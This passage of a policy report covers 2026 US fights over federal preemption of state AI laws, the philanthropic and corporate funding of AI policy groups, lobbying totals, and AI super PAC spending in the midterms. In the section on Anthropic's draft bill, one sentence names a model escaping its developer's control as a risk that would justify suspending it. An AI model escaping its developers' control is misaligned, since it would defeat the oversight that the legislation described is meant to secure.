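A developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, so one state's law on training can set the rule for the whole country, including people who never voted for the legislators who wrote it. Companies must also work out which of many state laws apply to them, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, adds that laws aimed at developers often regulate the technology itself rather than a specific misuse of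 it.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he attributes to companies adopting AI faster, so the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Bullock (2026), who opposed the June draft as written, makes a more persuasive argument for a federal system in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock expects that AI may create grave national-security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the resources and legal authority to handle these risks, and that it should start now because building the expertise will take years.

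Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, supports this by comparing the draft with existing state laws. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who could compete to be the least demanding. The state law doesn't explicitly let an agency write detailed standards to prevent this. Under the federal draft, CAISI could license auditors and revoke their licences. In California, xAI meets its legal duty to publish a safety plan with a bare, general document, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these plans.

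Bullock argues that if Congress does not pass a statute, officials will keep improvising, as they did in June when they used export controls against Anthropic, with little protection for the companies affected. Congress could pass such a statute without overriding any state law, but Obernolte made preemption a condition for a deal. Supporters of the bargain think a working federal system is worth more than the state laws it would displace.

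### The case for state laws

The states' defenders point to Congress's record. Blackburn said after the 2025 vote that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology". The signatories of the June letter call states the only enforcers protecting the public from AI harms. They also say the states have deliberately harmonised their few regulatory laws, so the feared patchwork has not appeared. They have a point about frontier AI, since Bullock finds the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. The claim is harder to believe of all 131 laws the states enacted in 2025.

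Bullock worries most that a three-year freeze would block laws that states have not passed yet. As AI becomes more capable, legislators will probably support measures that look politically unrealistic today, and state laws have been far easier to pass than federal ones. The freeze could therefore lock in rules designed for the models of 2026.

Nobody knew exactly what the draft would override, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does and not just at its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the court found that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

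By the same reasoning, a child-safety law for chatbots might not survive if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes instead that laws on companion chatbots would survive. If specialists disagreed about this, child-safety groups had good reason not to risk losing these laws.

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the draft's requirements would be "just words on paper" without enough federal workers to enforce them.

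Many of these objections concern the terms of the exchange. Bullock thinks most AI safety groups would support the bill, or at least stay neutral, if it clearly overrode only state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the subjects its federal rules cover.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, came close to that exchange. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors, or rules for those who deploy or use AI. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service.

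Representative Scott Peters, who supported both versions, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Five days later, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations, not including CCIA, praising the bill.

On 16 October, Politico published a different bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Its preemption of state laws also covered disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how the bill would work. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to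 more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department but need no licence, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

AI safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Bullock objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

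Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had only put its published ideas into legislative language for a few offices, and that the draft left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) found this reply inadequate in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because lawmakers treat a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. By 20 October Anthropic had called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that on 7 December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task.

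Advocates won a concession on preemption in four days, without a vote or a meeting of Congress. Their criticism worked partly because Anthropic depends on its reputation for taking safety seriously. It would do much less to move a trade association that openly opposes the audits.

### From a moratorium to a federal floor

On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterms, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more than it does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

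| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws on AI and automated decisions, for ten years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | The same field, for five years, with exemptions | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Transparency, audits and incident reporting |
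| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New developer obligations in those three areas | Transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the bill | Similar federal rules, as a minimum |

The change between the June and July versions is the best evidence that outside groups had influence. The sponsors asked for comments, critics asked for narrower preemption, and the next version narrowed it. Peters's remark supports the view that the comments influenced the revision, although he did not say which comments led to which changes.

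The midterms are a simpler explanation for the November change. The election gave Trahan the votes to ask for what her own side wanted, so she no longer had to concede as much to Republicans. She may have learned what her side wanted from the ads and letters.

Opponents of preemption have kept most state laws in force, but they have not yet won a federal law on frontier AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it by then. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and two colleagues, 2026) argues that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

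A federal floor would give companies less uniformity than they have lobbied for, and some state laws would be hard to compare with it. If the federal bill required a yearly audit by a licensed firm, and a state required two a year by any firm the developer chose, someone, probably a judge, would have to decide which law was more protective.

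## Who pays for AI policy work?

The groups that fought over preemption get their money from different sources. Unions collect dues from their members, and trade associations collect fees from member companies. Most nonprofit think tanks and advocacy groups depend on gifts. Those that worry about catastrophic risk get most of their gifts from a handful of funders, several of whom made their money in technology.

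### Philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors.

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. But these figures cover technical safety research, security and bringing people into the field ("fieldbuilding"), so they are a poor guide to what Washington policy groups receive. In early 2025, Coefficient's AI governance team,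 which also worked outside the United States, aimed to give away over $150 million a year.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, estimates how much eleven funders give to AI safety of every kind. The six largest by expected giving in 2026, counting one tie, include the following:

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder backed mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
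| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10 million | $20 million |

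Coefficient accounts for nearly three-quarters of the digest's 2025 total and a little over half of its 2026 total. Both shares are rough because some funders give through one another, and several of the 2026 figures are projections. Longview's, for example, is double its figure for the first half of the year.

Much more money may be coming from the AI companies' own shareholders. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) relays a projection from Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, which Berger compares to four or five more Gates Foundations. Anthropic has since listed its shares. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders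 have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI policy.

This money would depend on the success of the industry that the policy groups want to regulate. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI. If so, a crash would hurt both old and new donors at the same time.

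Foundations that care more about AI's effects on workers, democracy and culture have pooled some of their money. Ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, launched the Humanity AI coalition in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. The money is for education and the arts as well as policy.

Free-market think tanks rely on donors who were giving long before AI became a political issue. The Cato Institute takes no government money and raises most of its income from individuals. The industrialist Charles Koch, a co-founder of Cato, has also been a major funder of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. These groups' AI work is hard to trace to particular donors because a general gift may also pay for research on tax or trade, and public charities don't have to publish their donors' names.

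### Company gifts and government contracts

Companies also give to think tanks directly. ITIF's supporters include large technology companies, and the Center for a New American Security takes money from technology and defence companies as well as foundations. Companies' lobbying reports include these gifts only if they pay for lobbying, so the totals below exclude the rest.

RAND earns most of its revenue from the US government, partly by running research centres for the Defense Department. A contract normally pays for specified work, whereas a general-support grant lets the director choose the work. Federal contracting rules stop organisations from charging most lobbying costs to the government, so these contracts can pay for a think tank's researchers but not for a campaign for a bill.

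### How much of a group's budget one funder can cover

Groups can depend on the same funder to very different degrees. When Georgetown University launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) gave the centre $55 million over five years. This was about $11 million a year and made up most of the centre's initial funding. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million, at most about 5% of RAND's annual revenue of well over $300 million.

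Americans for Responsible Innovation falls between the two. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the group that averages $1.5 million a year, about 1.6 times the group's annual lobbying spending at its late-2024 rate. The group's budget also covers research, advertising and administration, so this ratio does not show the grant's share of the budget.

Outsiders often can't work out such shares precisely. Tax filings show a nonprofit's total revenue, but usually appear long after the money arrives and leave out donors' names. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants but withholds some where publicity could create safety risks, for instance in sensitive political or legal settings, so a total taken from its database is a minimum.

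A single typical-sized grant can cover a small group's whole budget. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects that closed in January 2026, gives a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A ten-person advocacy group might need about $1.6 million a year, which a grant near the top of that range could cover.

### How a group gets a grant

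Coefficient usually finds its grantees itself, though it sometimes invites applications. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages:

1. A grant investigator has a first conversation with the group and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Staff may skip this for a renewal of similar size.
2. The investigator examines the plan, the likely difficulties and how the group would use grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the group's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.
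3. Senior staff decide whether to recommend the grant, often within one or two weeks.
4. A separate funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, carries out legal checks and pays the money. In 2024 the median wait for a US nonprofit outside the university sector was 22 days.
5. The investigator asks for updates, commonly every six months. As the grant nears its end, Coefficient investigates again before deciding whether to renew it.

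At these speeds, a simple grant takes about two to four months from the start of the investigation. The third stage is effectively the final decision, since more than 99.5% of the grants that pass it get paid.

The choice of partner in the fourth stage matters to groups that lobby, because private foundations face tighter limits on funding lobbying than other funders do. Coefficient says its network of partners can support projects that involve lobbying. It doesn't normally ask grantees for formal written reports, but the law may require them for these grants.

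Coefficient has tried to speed up its grantmaking in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Other funders review applications on a set schedule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November, so a group that runs short of money in May can do little to get a decision sooner.

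### What a funder's policy adviser does

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy advertised for a Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, whom it expected to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. The job did not require grantmaking experience. At the grant sizes in Coefficient's later call for proposals, one adviser could fund as few as five groups or more than a hundred for a year.

Much of the adviser's work resembles a nonprofit director's. The adviser develops a strategy for advancing particular policies, builds coalitions, meets with officials and companies, and tells colleagues which proposals are politically viable. Unlike a nonprofit director, an adviser who thinks Washington lacks a certain kind of organisation can pay someone to start one.

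The advert's suggested goals included international agreements and testing requirements for advanced AI. When Open Philanthropy advertised again in October 2025, it listed neither. The new goals included evaluating frontier systems for national-security risks, and the ideal candidate was now committed to bipartisan approaches. These changes look like an adjustment to the Trump administration, though Open Philanthropy didn't give a reason.

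Coefficient Giving has since built a separate US AI policy team. In its summer 2026 job advert, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient expected new grantmakers to allocate "tens of millions of dollars per year", and sometimes much more. It wanted them to look for missing organisations and recruit founders instead of waiting for proposals. A program officer's salary is $255,500, plus a $24,500 retirement contribution. That salary exceeds the top of the range for every nonprofit post compared earlier, which could make it hard for grantees to keep their best people.

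Some of Coefficient Giving's policy staff come from groups it has funded. Caleb Watney, who leads its US policy work, co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient supported early on, according to Coefficient's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Others come from Congress. Zachary Atran, a senior policy adviser, had worked for Representative Ted Lieu and on the bipartisan House Task Force on AI, according to his Coefficient staff profile, *Zachary Atran*.

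People with this experience know which groups officials take seriously, but they may also have to judge former colleagues. When a grant investigator reports a conflict of interest, Coefficient Giving's lawyers can recommend telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case.

### How much companies spend on lobbying

Companies spend far more than nonprofits on lobbying, but there is no definitive total for AI because lobbying reports don't divide spending by subject. If a company pays a firm to lobby on AI, tax and immigration, the firm reports one sum for all three. Anyone estimating the total for AI has to decide which organisations to include and how much of their spending to count.

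The record of almost $130 million for 2025 comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The article adds up what outside lobbying firms earned from clients whose reports mentioned AI or any of dozens of related terms, including "robotics" and "smart glasses". The total includes the whole fee even if the report covered other subjects, which inflates it, but excludes lobbying by companies' own staff, which lowers it. Some of the money came from opponents of AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights and paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million.

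Even figures from the same news organisation can be hard to compare. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But an earlier Bloomberg Government article called a lower figure, $37.2 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, a record. The two articles probably used different methods, so their figures shouldn't go on the same graph.

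*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, adds up all federal lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. All three work mostly on AI, so the report doesn't have to divide their spending by subject. They spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Anthropic had already spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

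POGO's total leaves out the larger technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) cover more of these companies, but also count lobbying on other subjects, such as privacy. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* counts both AI and other lobbying by firms in health, finance, insurance and real estate that lobby on AI. Its total is the largest, but much of it probably has little to do with AI.

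| Source | Total | Period | Whose lobbying it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| POGO | About $7.5 million | July–September 2026 | All lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |
| Issue One | $41.8 million | January–June 2026 | All lobbying by 11 technology companies and leading trade associations |
| Moore | Over $105 million | 2025 | All lobbying by 11 large technology companies |
| Bloomberg Government | Almost $130 million | 2025 | Outside firms' fees from clients whose reports mention AI |
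| Truthout | $503 million | 2025 | All lobbying by health, finance, insurance and real-estate firms active on AI |

In *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. They searched lobbying reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. A lobbyist who raised AI once in the year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, so the figure measures how widespread AI lobbying has become rather than how much effort went into it.

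Because many lobbyists have several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs and found 6,110. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairs, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the other 18%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists working on AI, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63.

Opponents of AI regulation spend more on lobbying than supporters do. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated this imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some companies favour more oversight, and Coefficient funds groups that want it. Coefficient's billion-dollar AI budget doesn't correct the imbalance, because most of that money pays for other things. These lobbying totals exclude election spending, such as Anthropic's gifts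 to the political group Public First Action.

### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy, a small group that asked Congress for binding safety rules, closed in 2025 after its funding collapsed. In an appeal published that May, its executive director, Green-Lowe, wrote that the group needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten, with more than 90% going to salaries and health insurance. Meta's lobbying budget for the third quarter of 2026 works out to $1.6 million about every 25 days.

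The group had about $150,000 in the bank, enough to last until the end of the month. Green-Lowe had considered cutting staff but argued that the two lobbyists needed the others' support. Congressional offices had asked whom the group represented and whom it had consulted, and the group had lost credibility when nobody had time to find out. When he offered lower salaries in 2024, he found that the candidates had "serious and obvious problems".

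A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls, and raising enough to pay one employee for a year had taken about an hour of work. Green-Lowe hired staff expecting fundraising to stay this easy, but in 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half.

He had unsuccessfully asked eight funders for money, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and Manifund. By his account, none offered a specific criticism of the group's work. Some thought other projects were more promising, some no longer saw politics as a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the group wasn't worth funding. This is only his side, and funders often avoid giving rejected applicants their frankest reasons.

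People who replied to the appeal suggested other explanations. One person who worked in government relations thought that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors might have made federal policy work look risky to fund. Another suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow the industry down, but wasn't sure this had happened here. The same person pointed out that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the center.

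The field as a whole had money, and Coefficient's commitments to AI more than doubled that year, but the center had few other funders to ask. Of the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, six had already turned it down, counting a fund whose founder Green-Lowe had approached. Three others made no grants in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academic research. The last, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had just announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

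The refusals were not fully independent, since some funders were relying on what others had told them. In a field this small, a poor reputation, even if undeserved, can cost a group most of its possible income within a few months. The center's 501(c)(4) status made fundraising even harder because it could not offer donors a charitable deduction.

Green-Lowe listed five remaining possible sources of funding: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the Siegel Foundation, a private donor and a new appeal on Manifund. Even if all five had given nearly as much as he could reasonably hope for, the money would barely have covered the rest of the year. The private donor's gift was for a new charitable partner organisation that was still waiting for the IRS. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably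 not pay until September or October, at least three months after the center expected to lay off its staff.

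## What did AI money do in the 2026 elections?

In the 2026 midterms, AI investors, companies and policy advocates tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, as White reported in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). Many of the candidates they backed would have won anyway, and most of their candidates in close November races lost.

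### The cryptocurrency model

The AI groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake raises a very large amount of money, supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks those who want stricter rules. In 2024 it spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate race, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost, and The Argument concludes that this probably made many other candidates wary of proposing crypto regulation. Congress passed a major crypto bill the next year, although President Trump also wanted it.

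AI companies had a similar reason to care about elections, because Congress was considering the first national rules for their industry. According to the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, the companies first courted the incoming Trump administration in late 2024, then turned to Congress after that produced results. The first big AI super PAC appeared in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws.

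### Two rival networks, and Meta

That super PAC was Leading the Future. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It supports Republicans through a super PAC called American Mission and Democrats through one called Think Big.

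Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Their network consists of a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, and three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which supports candidates from either party. The network supports stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws.

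Leading the Future says it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Public First Action says it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026 (CNBC, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). Public First Action doesn't publish its donors' names.

The two networks' positions are closer than their spending against each other might suggest. Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul got the legislature to weaken its reporting rules and penalties. Carson told CNBC that preempting state laws would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed comprehensive rules. The networks mainly disagree about how much Congress must require of AI companies before it overrides state laws.

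Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which covers several states, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. White's total covers only federal seats, so it excludes these committees' state spending. Leading the Future also funded a committee that supported Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026).

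### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In April, Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that Anthropic had forbidden the group to spend the first gift on campaign ads, which many journalists had assumed it would fund. Anthropic disclosed the condition only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either gift to "influence the election of any candidate".

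Anthropic's gifts may still help the network in elections. If Public First Action spends the $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on campaigns while keeping campaigning under half of its total spending. Transformer also argues Public First gained from the mistaken belief that Anthropic was paying for its election work, because this made the network look like a credible rival to Leading the Future.

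Education and campaigning are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging people to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad may not count as political activity under tax law, since it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic's condition does not apply to its executives' personal donations. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

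### The Bores race

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Of this, $21.3 million (42%) went on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him.

Estimates of spending by super PACs that support AI safety rules vary. Sledge's total implies that Public First spent about $13 million, while Stan puts the figure at about $15 million. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all such super PACs, including smaller ones outside the Public First network.

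Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and promised after winning to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores didn't keep a supporter of AI regulation from winning. Public First spent even more supporting Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Public First's network had wanted to be able to say it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

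Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks on Bores had backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he credited the backlash with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. This is hard to test because Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least $5 million, and their ads may have helped him more than any backlash did. But a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign like that one, according to a news report that Encode reposted.

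### Spending in the general election

By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Another, less dramatic explanation is that a group seeking a bipartisan AI law needs allies in both parties and may not care much which party has the majority. It can win some of them cheaply by supporting incumbents who are going to keep their seats anyway.

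Spending in the last week probably raised the 5% figure slightly. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other close November race. That alone is about 6% of the $79 million, although some of it may have paid for her primary runoff. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

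Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Some of the spending is hard to trace. Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

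### What the win rates show

Most of the candidates backed by the two networks won their early primaries. CNBC found in July that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11 races, all except Bores's.

A group can get a record like this even if its money doesn't change any results. Suppose it backs 18 candidates who each have a 99% chance of winning and two who each have a 50% chance. On average, about 94% of its candidates will win.

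Most of Fairshake's wins in 2026 came in races where its candidate was already the favourite. A newsletter reported that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It also lost its largest bet when Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto money spent to stop him.

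For AI money, the most useful post-election list comes from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. By the next morning, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. AI groups had been active in nine of them:

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), including her runoff | Graham lost |
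| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First's network for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 against her from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |
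| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First's network for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First's network against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 from another super PAC for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |

The spending in Michigan, Maine and Iowa came from a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future, which also bought an ad in Kansas.

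These losses don't prove that AI money hurts candidates. An AI group backed the Republican in eight of the nine races, and seven of those Republicans lost in a year when Democrats won close races across the country. For the same reason, Rutinel might have beaten Evans in Colorado without Public First's support.

These results also may not reflect voters' views on AI policy, because voters may not have known that AI was involved. Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination.

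One of the more direct contests between the two networks took place in Illinois. Think Big spent more than $1 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr. return to Congress, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). Jackson lost the Democratic primary to Donna Miller. Public First can claim only part of the credit, because Jackson had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013 and Fairshake had spent more than $800,000 against another of Miller's opponents.

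### What this means for a governance director

The same person can now run both policy advocacy and election spending. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and also heads Public First Action. In July, Public First Action planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. Carson told Roll Call (2026) that congressional staff are "a very important audience for the work I do".

An aide who meets one of Carson's lobbyists may well know about the super PACs. The lobbyist doesn't need to mention them, and offering election support in return for a vote could be bribery. Even so, the aide may wonder whether the network will support or attack the member in the next primary. This could help the lobbyist get a meeting, but it could also make the aide treat honest technical advice as political pressure.

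Election spending can affect members whom neither network has targeted. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White argued that one new member would have little effect on AI law, and that a major aim of the super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates". A governance director at a charity cannot take part in this spending but has to deal with its effects. A congressional aide may like a proposal for stricter tests of frontier models but still worry about who will pay for ads against it.

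Some groups have tried to make accepting AI money a political liability. In April, advocacy organisations sent a group of Democrats a letter urging them to reject support from Leading the Future, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A charity would need legal advice before signing a letter like that, because signing comes close to taking a side in an election.

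The November results probably made lawmakers less afraid of the industry's super PACs. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear that it would beat them, and Brown's return weakens that threat. But members in safe seats have more to fear from a primary than from a general election, because fewer people vote in primaries and a few million dollars can buy a lot of attention. Leading the Future still has $20 million, and the next congressional primaries are in 2028.

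## How do organisations find and train their staff?

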